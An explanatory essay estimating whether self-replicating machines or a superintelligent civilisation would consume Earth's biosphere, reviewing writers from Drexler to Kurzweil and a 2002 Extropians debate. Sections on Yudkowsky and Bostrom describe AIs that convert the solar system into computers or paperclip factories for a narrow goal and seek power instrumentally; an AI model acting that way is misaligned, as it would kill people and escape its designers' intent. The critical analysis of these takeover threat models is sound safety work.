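# Would a post-singularity expansion consume Earth's biosphere?

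## The question, and the quantities needed to answer it

Some writers have argued that a fast-growing superintelligent or posthuman civilisation would use up Earth's surface and end biological life there. (A posthuman is a descendant or creation of human beings, changed so much by technology that it is no longer human in the ordinary sense.) The argument developed between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s among people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence and to build things atom by atom. In its best-known version, popularly called "gray goo", microscopic machines turn every living thing into copies of themselves. In other versions, factories that build more factories might cover the land, or their heat might make the planet unlivable. In every version, machines multiply while the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the surface conditions they depend on) is limited in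 size.

### The terms

The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans take over the development of technology and humans can no longer predict how things will change. This sense of the word comes largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, who hoped technology would help people overcome the limits of human biology, spent two weeks trying to establish what he meant. In the collected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it. He adds that this leaves the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Robin Hanson, an economist who had hoped for a more precise claim, replied that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes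 will come when superhumans do.

Hanson's complaint seems fair. Neither of Vinge's two points concerns matter, energy or land, so a singularity in his sense could happen without any damage to the biosphere. Anyone who expects it to consume the biosphere has to add premises about physical growth.

Vinge also distinguished a hard takeoff, in which ability goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in minutes to weeks, from a soft one, which takes years or longer. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second, though he called such a bet foolish. Both terms describe growth in ability, but a mind might become superhuman in an afternoon and still not have its first factory until years later. The quantity that matters for the biosphere is the machines' doubling time, which is how long their number or mass takes to double.

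Three more terms recur in this literature. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from its surroundings, such as a bacterium, a nanomachine or an automated factory. Computronium is matter rearranged to compute as well as physics, or the available technology, allows. A mind that wants ever more computation would have a motive to turn forests into computronium. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

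### Could, would, and who dies

Whether an expansion could destroy the biosphere depends on physics, chemistry and engineering, but whether it would do so depends on what the expanding civilisation wants, what else it could use, and who could stop it. People arguing about this often switch between the two questions. Proving that machines could digest a forest doesn't show that anyone would use them that way, and a civilisation that cares nothing for forests can't harm them if it lacks the means.

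The end of humanity and the end of other life are also separate events. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that since civilisation began, the mass of plants has roughly halved and the mass of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold. Over the same period, people and their livestock multiplied so much that the total mass of mammals rose fourfold. Species now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the background rate, according to *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*. So a civilisation can destroy much of the living world and still flourish. Conversely, a disease that killed every human would be an existential catastrophe but would remove only about one part in nine thousand of the carbon in living things.

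In an intermediate case, Earth ends up lifeless while posthumans live on as software. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the posthumans count as humanity. Either way, Earth-bound life, meaning humans and other organisms that remain biological and live on Earth, dies out.

### Three ways to lose a biosphere

Machines could use living things as material or fuel. The standard analysis of this danger is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He observes that almost no other natural material can serve as both. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with 0.032 per cent for the rocks of the crust, and many proposed nanomachines consist largely of carbon. Unlike rock, it also burns.

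Machines could instead starve living things by taking their land and light. Freitas quotes the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's warning that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones even with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s. Human farming is a mild case of this kind of competition. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an estimate that people appropriate about a third of all plant growth on land, making it unavailable to other organisms.

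A civilisation could also kill the biosphere as a side effect, without wanting anything in it. Every use of energy ends as waste heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space. Industry can also poison water or alter the air.

The one large industrial expansion on record did most of its damage by displacing living things. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) added up the world's buildings, roads, machines and other solid artefacts and found that the material came overwhelmingly from rock and minerals. Some of the lost plants went for timber and firewood, but plant mass halved mainly because people cleared and managed land, and hardly at all because they needed living matter to build with.

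### How much there is

Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10^15 kg and their total mass at about 5 × 10^15 kg. Both figures now look too high. The census by Bar-On and colleagues gives 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10^14 kg, uncertain by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, so that Freitas's number falls somewhat beyond the upper end. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of the total, bacteria 70, fungi 12 and animals 2. About 15 per cent lies deep underground, mostly in microbes that a disaster at the surface might never reach, which leaves about 4.7 × 10^14 kg in more exposed places. As for total mass, Elhacham and colleagues give 1.1 × 10^15 kg dry and 2.2 × 10^15 kg with the water included. (The dry mass of all life happens to match the figure that Freitas gave for its carbon alone. The two are easy to confuse.)

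Ecologists measure yearly plant growth as net primary production, which is the carbon plants fix by photosynthesis minus what they release through respiration. Freitas cites averages of 0.426 kg of carbon per square metre on land and 0.14 kg at sea. Multiplied by the areas of ice-free land and ocean, about 1.3 × 10^14 and 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, these give roughly 55 and 50 billion tonnes a year, or about 10^14 kg in total. The averages are old, but the total changes slowly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting biological production trends over land and ocean*, used satellite data for 2003 to 2021 and found a rise on land, a fall at sea, and a net gain of 0.11 billion tonnes a year, with an uncertainty slightly larger than the gain. The whole living stock thus equals little more than five years' growth, so plants cut off from light would have only a small reserve to draw on.

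Earth's disc, with a radius of 6.37 × 10^6 metres, intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of the sunlight that drives this growth. Clouds, ice and ground reflect some 30 per cent, and the planet absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 W. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as 655 exajoules (1 EJ is 10^18 joules), an average of 20.8 terawatts, or 2.1 × 10^13 W. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a total just above 600 EJ, about 19 TW, presumably because its compilers count some sources differently. Twenty terawatts is close enough for any purpose below, and the absorbed sunlight is nearly 6,000 times as much.

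These numbers make it less likely that a large, long-lived civilisation would consume the biosphere for fuel. Freitas assumes that a kilogram of living matter yields about 10^7 joules of usable chemical energy, so burning all life on Earth would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. That would run present-day human industry for some 34 years, but the Sun delivers the same amount to Earth in about two days. Living matter is attractive fuel for a small machine that needs energy quickly. A civilisation that intends to stay would gain far more from using the land under the forests and the sunlight that falls on it, so displacement looks like the more serious threat from anything large and long-lived.

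The last quantity is the mass of human-made things. Elhacham and colleagues find that it equalled the dry mass of all life, 1.1 × 10^15 kg, in 2020, give or take six years. In 1900 it was 3 per cent of that. It has doubled about every 20 years and grows by about 30 billion tonnes a year, most of it concrete and gravel.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A population of machines that starts with mass M₀ and doubles every interval T has mass M₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t, so it reaches mass M after T × log₂(M/M₀). If we take 10^15 kg as a round figure for the biosphere, one kilogram of replicators needs about 50 doublings to reach that mass (log₂ 10^15 ≈ 49.8). This takes 1.4 hours if each doubling takes 100 seconds, which Freitas regards as about the minimum copying time for a simple nanomachine. It takes about 50 days if each doubling takes a day, and about 50 years if each takes a year. The table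 adds two other starting masses and a doubling time of 20 minutes, typical of the fastest bacteria.

| Starting mass | Doublings to 10^15 kg | 100 seconds each | 20 minutes each | 1 day each | 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nanomachine of 70 million atoms (1.7 × 10^-18 kg) | 109 | 3 hours | 36 hours | 109 days | 109 years |
| 1 kg | 50 | 1.4 hours | 17 hours | 50 days | 50 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 30 | 50 minutes | 10 hours | 30 days | 30 years |

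From the top row to the bottom, the starting mass grows by a factor of about 6 × 10^23, but the time falls by less than a factor of four. Raising the doubling time from 100 seconds to one year, a factor of about 300,000, lengthens the total time by the same factor. Errors in the size of the biosphere matter as little as errors in the starting mass, since the correction to Freitas's carbon figure removes only one doubling. Whether machines could overrun the planet within hours therefore depends mostly on how fast they copy themselves and very little on how many escaped.

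In the 1998 discussion, Hanson estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and computing power kept growing at its then-current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He doubted that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. At that rate, fifty doublings would take a century.

Doubling time can be a little shorter than copying time. Freitas assumes in his growth formula that each part starts working as soon as it is built, before the whole machine is complete. The population then grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each copying time, and a 10^15-fold increase takes 35 copying times instead of 50. He expects that in practice, in most designs, a machine would start working only once it was complete.

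Growth of this kind is also easy to overlook until late. Ten doublings before the machines reach their final mass, they weigh only about a thousandth of it. The time left to notice and respond is then ten years if the doubling time is one year, or about 17 minutes if it is 100 seconds.

All of this holds only while material, energy and room last, and each doubling takes as much material as the whole population already contains. A single bacterium of about 10^-15 kg, doubling every 20 minutes, would in theory reach 10^15 kg in 33 hours. Yet after more than three billion years, bacteria hold about an eighth of the carbon in living things. Some 90 per cent of their mass is deep underground, where Bar-On and colleagues report that it renews itself only over months to thousands of years. Freitas attributes the limits on fast-breeding bacteria to their being able to digest only certain forms of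 living matter, and only within narrow ranges of temperature and acidity. A machine that could use more kinds of material might get further, so bacteria do not rule out the danger, but they do show that a short doubling time in good conditions is very weak evidence of what a replicator would do to a planet.

Lack of room can end exponential growth even where material is plentiful. Machines in the middle of a spreading patch have already consumed everything near them, so only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. If the edge advances over flat ground at a steady speed v, the patch has an area of πv²t² after time t, so doubling the time only quadruples the mass. At 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind, the edge would take 23 days to get from one point to the far side of the Earth, however quickly the machines behind it copied themselves. The 1.4 hours in the table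 is possible only if the machines start in a great many places at once.

Energy also limits growth. Human energy use would have to double between twelve and thirteen times to equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That would take nearly 700 years at the 1.3 per cent growth that the IEA reports for 2025, but less than thirteen years if the economy and its energy use doubled every year. The mass of human-made things has already reached 10^15 kg, almost all of it made from rock, so such an economy would start with far more than a kilogram.

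## How singularity writers described the danger to living things, 1986 to 2005

In a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a self-expanding economy that began with a single "egg machine". Its offspring would multiply and specialise like the cells of a bird until they formed an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spacecraft or raise chickens. People would control it throughout, but Dyson thought unwise use would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He gave no mechanism or date, and he expected the same machines, used wisely, to solve humanity's economic problems.

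Freitas and Merkle trace this fear back to writers of the 1910s. They also quote Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which the survivors of a war can't tell a network of automatic factories that the fighting is over. The factories keep searching the planet for ore and using it up.

The main texts, from Eric Drexler's 1986 book to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, give four accounts of why living things would die. The first is accident, in which machines escape from people who meant no harm. The second is competition, in which machines outgrow or outbid living things for land, energy and material. The third is indifference, in which a powerful mind uses up the biosphere for a purpose unrelated to living things. The fourth is willing succession, in which people give way to their machine descendants and don't regret it. Several authors use more than one of these accounts.

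### Drexler's accident

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things by putting molecules in place. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator. Drexler imagined artificial plants that might crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything. The bacteria would blow about like pollen, copy themselves quickly and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas proposed calling this "global ecophagy" instead of the popular name, "gray goo".

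Elsewhere in the book, Drexler supposes that a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds. One machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, and within two days the population would outweigh the Earth if the raw materials lasted. At that rate, the single nanomachine in the table above would match the biosphere's mass in about 30 hours. But the wind would take about three weeks to carry machines to the far side of the planet. "Days" is therefore too short for an outbreak that begins in one laboratory, though it could be right for one that begins in many places.

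Drexler had no doubt that this would be a loss. He wrote that replicators able to wipe out life might be superior in an evolutionary sense yet less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. He pointed out that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies, and concluded that humanity had to prevent certain kinds of accident. He proposed defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere.

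Freitas and Merkle draw the opposite lesson from natural replicators. They argue that people have lived with bacteria, insects and horses for thousands of years and have managed the risks well enough to expect more success. But those organisms have rivals, predators and diseases, so our record with them is poor evidence about a machine that nothing has evolved to eat.

A better reply to Drexler is that replicators can be designed not to work outside the factory. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, drew up guidelines forbidding artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Developers could, for example, make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* claims that molecular manufacturing poses no risk of accidental gray goo, although the laws of physics do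 not appear to rule such machines out and someone might build one on purpose. The claim is too strong unless every developer follows the rules. Still, a machine that can't work outside the factory can't overrun a forest by accident, and if most machines are of that kind, the main danger is that someone will deliberately build one that can.

### Succession and the price of land

In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that the change might happen almost instantly and that the human race could become physically extinct. He did not describe what would happen to forests or oceans. He used people's treatment of animals to suggest how superhumans might treat people.

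In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would reach human ability in the 2030s and then work ever faster and on ever smaller scales "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". He wrote that humanity would have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view, and he didn't present the prediction as a warning. Moravec (1994) expressed the same view in the title of a shorter version, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

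His plan nevertheless protects Earth for a time. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities would push robot companies into space. People who stayed human would live on pensions funded by taxes on robot industry, in ecological preserves if they liked. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited powers would have to give up legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave Earth. Without such rules, he feared, transformed humans "might routinely trample the planet", by accident or on purpose.

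The arrangement seems unlikely to last. Moravec wants to build the laws into the companies' minds, but he concedes that they will matter less once companies in space have lost touch with Earth and begun to redesign themselves. He expects entities that fall behind in space to be "eaten", which may happen routinely to people who leave Earth too late. He relies on the companies that still obey the laws to defend Earth.

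He also argues that superintelligence could grow for a very long time before it had even a slight effect on the galaxy. That is true, if only because nothing can cross the galaxy faster than light. But a 1,000-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would match the mass of the whole asteroid belt, about 2.4 × 10^21 kg, in 51 years. The planets, including Earth, would then be the nearest large source of material.

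In his later book *Robot*, Moravec considered what might happen without the taxes. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. He compared this to the fate of South America's marsupials. He believed northern mammals eliminated most of them within a few thousand years after the Panama land bridge rose. The comparison is shaky. The Virginia opossum, a marsupial whose ancestors came from South America, now lives as far north as Canada. But the economic argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because land goes to whoever can pay for it.

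Moravec thought governments could use taxes to keep humans comfortable, perhaps for a long time. But votes and pensions protect only people. Wild plants and animals own nothing, so they would probably lose their land well before humans did, unless an owner or electorate was willing to pay to keep it for them.

### Joy's case for giving the technologies up

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and a co-designer of widely used software, so his essay was hard to dismiss as anti-technology. In his view, robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines are more dangerous than earlier weapons because they can copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals.

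Joy took the idea that the biosphere could be destroyed, and how quickly, directly from Drexler. He added that the destruction could begin with a simple laboratory accident, though he also feared deliberate release. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years, but it had not come when that period ended in 2020.

Joy considered and rejected two ways to escape the danger. People might leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. They might build Drexler's shield, but an automatic immune system for the whole planet could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. Joy instead proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to verify compliance in laboratories and on computer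 networks, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty, which had no inspection system, and then ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Joy admitted that relinquishment would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Nanotechnology might also be harder to monitor than nuclear tests, which release radioactivity that other countries can measure, because a nanotechnology laboratory might look much like any other.

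Freitas and Merkle report that in 2003 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. In the final law, the study covered only whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### The environmentalist objection

Joy calls humans the endangered species in his subtitle, and he describes gray goo as a depressing end to "our human adventure on Earth". James Bell, who wrote for a Chicago environmental group, objected that the whole discussion of the singularity left out the other species. Kurzweil's website published his *Technotopia and the Death of Nature* (Bell, 2002) in May 2002, the same month that members of the Extropians list argued over how long Earth would last. Bell writes that a mass extinction has already begun, caused by resource extraction,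 industrial farming, introduced animals and population growth. He concludes that nature and technology are competing as well as combining, and that in the end "there could be only one winner".

Of the five writers, only Bell treats the death of other species as the main harm. Vinge used animals only as a comparison. Moravec admired the diversity of the biosphere but expected machines to exceed it, as though new kinds of machine could make up for lost species. Drexler, who held that success in competition did not make a replicator valuable, came closer to treating other life as worth having. Joy wrote respectfully about his grandmother's sense of "the order of life".

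He gives little evidence for a link with the singularity. Bulldozers and ploughs cause the losses he describes, and he doesn't argue that smarter machines would clear more land. His forecast that up to a fifth of all species would disappear within 30 years also looks too high. A common estimate is that one species in a million dies out each year under natural conditions. Even at 1,000 times that rate, only about 3 per cent would disappear in 30 years.

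Bell also wrongly credits Joy with estimating a 30 to 50 per cent chance of human extinction around the time of the singularity. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Bell seems to have merged their estimates.

In notes accompanying the article, Gar Smith quotes two people who thought Joy's remedy was hopeless. Vinge had written that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Kurzweil said that only a totalitarian ban could stop technology. Neither remark rules out giving up one narrow class of machine, which is close to what Kurzweil later supported.

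### Minds with other purposes

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, analysed a case in which an AI destroys the world to carry out a harmless request. None of the writers discussed so far relied on such a case. Someone asks the AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, killing everyone. The Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* page tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

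Yudkowsky called this one of the failures that people most often asked him about, and he thought designers could avoid it. A well-meaning AI might cause it through shortsightedness, by failing to work out that its plan would harm the people it served. As a safeguard, the AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect and think longer about actions that affected a lot. He expected smaller mistakes of the same type to appear in the laboratory first, and he argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert a solar system could also notice that doing so was unfriendly.

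The last argument works only for an AI that already cares about being friendly. Designers could instead make the proof the AI's ultimate goal, without specifying that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. Such an AI would notice the deaths and continue. Yudkowsky saw this possibility but thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" by designers could bring it about, a judgement that offers no protection if they are careless. He also observed that very different goals can lead a mind to seek more power to achieve them. An AI could therefore compete with living things for resources without being hostile to them.

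The scenario has no timetable, but energy sets some limits. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The sunlight that strikes the planet would take some 40 million years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's entire output would supply it in about a week. An AI that relied on sunlight would therefore need a vast array of collectors in space before it could use the whole planet as material. The biosphere would die far earlier, as soon as machines covered the land or the collectors blocked the sunlight.

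The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these dangers a common framework in *Existential Risks* (2002). He divided threats into bangs, which are sudden disasters, and three slower or less complete kinds of failure he called crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Under bangs he described bacterium-sized robots that could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out its sunlight. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental gray goo sixth. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was again one that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem.

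Bostrom's definition of an existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, not just humanity, so it would exclude an expansion that killed every wild organism while posthumans flourished. The definition doesn't imply that such a loss is acceptable, but anyone who ranks dangers by it alone will give the loss no weight.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom replaced the mathematical problem with the goal of making paperclips. A superintelligence with this as its top goal turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. An AI solving one problem might finish, but one making as many paperclips as possible can always use more matter. Bostrom proposes friendliness as the top goal instead, and argues that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures on Earth, should receive a significant share of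 the superintelligence's benefits. This view would count an elephant's death as a loss to the elephant, but plants, and ecosystems as such, would matter only through the sentient creatures that need or value them.

### Kurzweil's merger and his two-stage attack

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combines willing succession with a warning about replicators. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines around the middle of the century, and that their intelligence will then spread outward until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe. He welcomes this and sees no extinction in it, because he regards the merged beings as human. However, the choice to merge would be open only to people, and not to other living things such as forests and whales.

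His warning concerns replicators that attack in two stages. He accepts that machines starting in one place would need weeks to travel round the globe, and he supposes that they spend those weeks spreading thinly through living matter, using only one carbon atom in every 10^15. Then they all begin to multiply in place, and fifty doublings of 100 seconds each would consume the rest in about 90 minutes. By the modern census of living carbon, the machines would together contain only about half a kilogram of it before the second stage, so they would be very difficult to notice in time. Somebody would still have to design this attack, because the machines must delay multiplying for weeks while the material they need is all around them.

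Kurzweil estimated that living things contain about 10^45 carbon atoms, which is some 36,000 times the actual number. He also estimated that a single machine's descendants could in principle consume all living things in three and a half hours. His error in the carbon count accounts for only 15 doublings, or 25 minutes, of that time.

For defence he returned to Drexler's immune system, and argued that it would itself have to replicate to keep up with an attacker. He kept the shield despite Joy's worry about autoimmune disease, but accepted a narrow form of relinquishment, in which developers would forgo machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, as the Foresight guidelines already required.

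## The Extropians debate of May 2002: a few days or a thousand years

Three years before Kurzweil's book, members of the Extropians mailing list argued over how long Earth would last once a singularity had begun, with answers ranging from less than a day to more than a thousand years. The list belonged to the circle around the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, in 1994, and Drexler also spoke. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says the members' outlook can be called libertarian transhumanism with only a slight loss of meaning. He recalls with some unease that Moravec, a hero to many of them, once told an interviewer that people would be "left behind like the second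 stage of a rocket".

Three members did most of the early arguing in the thread, titled *Post Singularity Earth*. Robert Bradbury had proposed the Matrioshka brain, a computer the size of a solar system, built as nested shells around a star. Eugen Leitl expected artificial minds to evolve much as living things do. Lee Corbin mostly asked questions, some of them very good. They wrote quickly and joked a good deal, so it would be unfair to hold them to every figure. All three took superintelligence seriously, but they still disagreed about what it could do to Earth.

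### The last 1 per cent of Earth

On 10 May, Corbin compared a superintelligence to an oil tycoon who hears that an Indian reservation still has 1 per cent of America's oil and would think only about how to get at it. Corbin wondered how many tons the last 1 per cent of Earth came to. Bradbury answered the next day that it was 5.9 × 10^22 kg, or 6.48 × 10^21 tons, which is 648 billion tons for each of ten billion people. The figure in kilograms is right, but the figure in tons is the weight of the whole planet, so each person's share should be about 6.5 billion tons, a hundredth of Bradbury's figure.

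The slip doesn't affect his argument, but mass is a poor measure of harm to the biosphere. All living things, including the water in them, make up less than a billionth of Earth's mass. Miners who took only a thousandth of the planet could strip its surface to a depth of about 4 km and leave nothing alive on it.

Bradbury thought Earth would last because it is so hard to take apart. Removing the interior would take away the planet's gravity, and with it the atmosphere, while turning the interior into computronium in place would require so much cooling that he imagined towers 100 km high all over the globe. He expected the most carbon-rich material to be used first, starting with Saturn's moon Titan and Neptune's moon Triton, followed by Uranus and everything beyond it, with iron-rich planetary cores near the end. Even very intelligent machines would still need time and energy to lift material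 out of gravity wells and move it around the solar system. He concluded that humanity would have "at least a thousand years or so" to adapt, and that a hard takeoff was therefore doubtful, at least in the physical world.

Corbin agreed that the iron core was safe, but he asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't radically transform Earth's surface within days or weeks of its arrival. He wrote that in some likely scenarios people wouldn't have a thousand minutes (about 17 hours).

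Bradbury's message doesn't answer this. A machine can use a forest without lifting it out of Earth's gravity well, and it doesn't need 100-km cooling towers to cover a field. His preference for carbon counts against him, because the nearest carbon-rich material to any machine built on Earth is living matter. Titan's air alone contains well over a hundred times as much carbon as all Earth's organisms, so it would eventually matter more to a civilisation that wanted carbon in bulk, but a machine that needed carbon immediately would take it from nearby plants.

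The order is also hard to reconcile with his reasons. Uranus has a deeper gravity well than Earth, with an escape speed of about 21 km a second compared with Earth's 11. Sunlight is about ninety times weaker at Titan than at Earth, and about nine hundred times weaker at Triton, so machines there would need another power source.

He also didn't show where the thousand years came from. Distance can't account for it, since the Cassini probe reached Saturn in seven years and Voyager 2 reached Neptune in twelve, but economic growth might. Lorrey (1999) quotes a 1999 exchange in which Bradbury cited Freeman Dyson's calculation that an economy growing by 1 per cent a year would need the Sun's entire output after 3,000 years. To get there in 1,000 years, energy use would have to grow by about 3 per cent a year, which industrial economies have often managed. Ordinary growth would therefore take roughly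 a millennium to fill the solar system. Earth could become uninhabitable much earlier. At the same 3 per cent, it would take under 300 years for energy use to equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the heat would be ruinous if most of that energy were used on Earth.

### What "a few days" takes for granted

Leitl sided with Corbin on speed. In a passage Bradbury quotes, he claimed that the fuel on the surface and in the top few metres of humus was enough to radically transform Earth's surface in a few days.

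He was probably right about the amount of fuel. Humus is seldom metres deep, but the top metre of the world's soils holds about 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly three times as much as living things do. Burning the soil carbon and the living matter together would release roughly 7 × 10^22 joules, or about 500 million joules for each square metre of ice-free land. A present-day steelworks uses that much energy to make about 25 kg of steel. So there is enough energy to replace the plants with a layer of machinery, although releasing it within days would heat the planet severely.

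Bradbury objected that no AI could develop a way to turn raw materials into computronium in a few days. He cited Drexler's estimate that atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in some 10^148 patterns, of which even the most advanced AI could explore only a minute fraction in that time. Corbin and Leitl replied that the AI wouldn't need the best design, and Leitl added that physical constraints almost determine the solution anyway. Their argument was stronger, since evolution produced bacteria that can live almost anywhere without trying more than a tiny fraction of the possible molecules.

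But Leitl also made a claim that weakened the case for a few days, apparently without noticing. To show that computronium was not especially difficult, he wrote that people could make it with the technology of 2002 "after ~decade of R&D". If so, an AI that started from the same point would have to do ten years' work before its few days began. To fit that work into three days, it would have to go about 1,200 times as fast. It might well think that much faster, but much of the work would consist of experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make crystals grow faster. The estimate of a decade also looks too low, as nobody had produced such a material by 2012 or has produced one since.

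Besides, his claim about the surface requires a machine that could dig up soil, extract energy and parts from it, and build copies of itself outdoors. He described making computronium by purifying molecules and letting them assemble into a crystal. That would solve only a small part of the problem, since a crystal that computes in a clean vessel may not work in mud.

Yudkowsky (1999) made the same assumption more openly in an earlier message to the list, saying that the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic". He listed what it would take: a planetary computer network, some open-source code for an AI able to improve itself, and a badly secured laboratory at Zyvex, a company founded to build molecular assemblers. "Or at least that's the idea," he added. Because the list includes a working assembler laboratory, most of the slow physical work is already complete before his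 timeline begins.

Leitl's second reason for expecting speed was that a "hot spot", the place where the takeoff begins, would be so far ahead in technology that it would completely rule everywhere else. Corbin also expected the centre to dominate, but he thought that in its first minutes an AI would consume tons of nearby material and have no use for anything kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about a nanosecond to travel a foot, so a few kilometres would be a long way to a very fast mind.

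If that is right, the rest of the biosphere would be spared for a while. A mind that wanted to stay compact could use a cubic kilometre of rock, which weighs about a thousandth as much as all living things, without disturbing the Amazon. It would still need power and somewhere to send its heat, and both needs would eventually make it expand.

Leitl answered that Corbin was thinking only of passive transport. Hypersonic aircraft could dust the globe with machines, or ballistic missiles could scatter them. Growth might be slow at first, he wrote, but would then be "lightning quick after some setup time". Missiles would remove the limit that wind places on an outbreak from a single laboratory, since a missile can reach the far side of the Earth in less than an hour. Machines spreading from each landing point at 10 metres a second would cover a circle 860 km in radius within a day, so about a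 hundred well-placed landings would be enough to cover all the land.

The answer therefore depends on the setup time, which Leitl never estimated. During that time somebody or something must invent the soil-eating machine, make it reliable, build or seize the missiles, and load them, all without being stopped. A few days may be a fair guess for the length of the last stage, but we can infer very little from it about how long people would have between the arrival of a superhuman mind and the loss of the biosphere.

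Leitl wrote that humans "do not register" in an ecology of postbiological machines, and that most people without protection would die within hours or days. He had also suggested that people might survive the transformation if the machines knocked them out and wrapped them in cocoons, either to keep their bodies alive or to upload their minds. Once the surface is gone, a rescue of this sort is almost the only way people could survive, and it would leave out nearly every other species.

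### Leaving Earth first

Bradbury thought an AI would do better to go into space than to spread across Earth's surface. He argued that people had already reached space, so an AI could presumably get there early on and then improve itself in an environment to which humans adapt badly. Corbin objected that getting into space is much harder than spreading across the surface. Bradbury replied that the AI would need to launch only a small amount of matter, because it could send everything else as a signal.

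Each was right about a different quantity. It takes at least 63 million joules to get one kilogram clear of Earth's gravity. That is about 17 kilowatt-hours, the electricity a household might use in a day or two, though real rockets need far more. A small seed therefore takes little energy to launch. Shipping out building material would make little sense by comparison, since each kilogram would take about six times the energy that a kilogram of living matter yields as fuel.

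The seed would have to get its material where it landed. Bradbury suggested throwing a nanorobot onto a near-Earth asteroid, where it could turn the rock into computronium while receiving better designs from home. He calculated that an asteroid 1 km in size could hold the equivalent of 4.2 × 10^20 human brains, before allowing for power and cooling. He used the volume of a sphere 1 km in radius, so his figure is eight times too large for an asteroid 1 km across.

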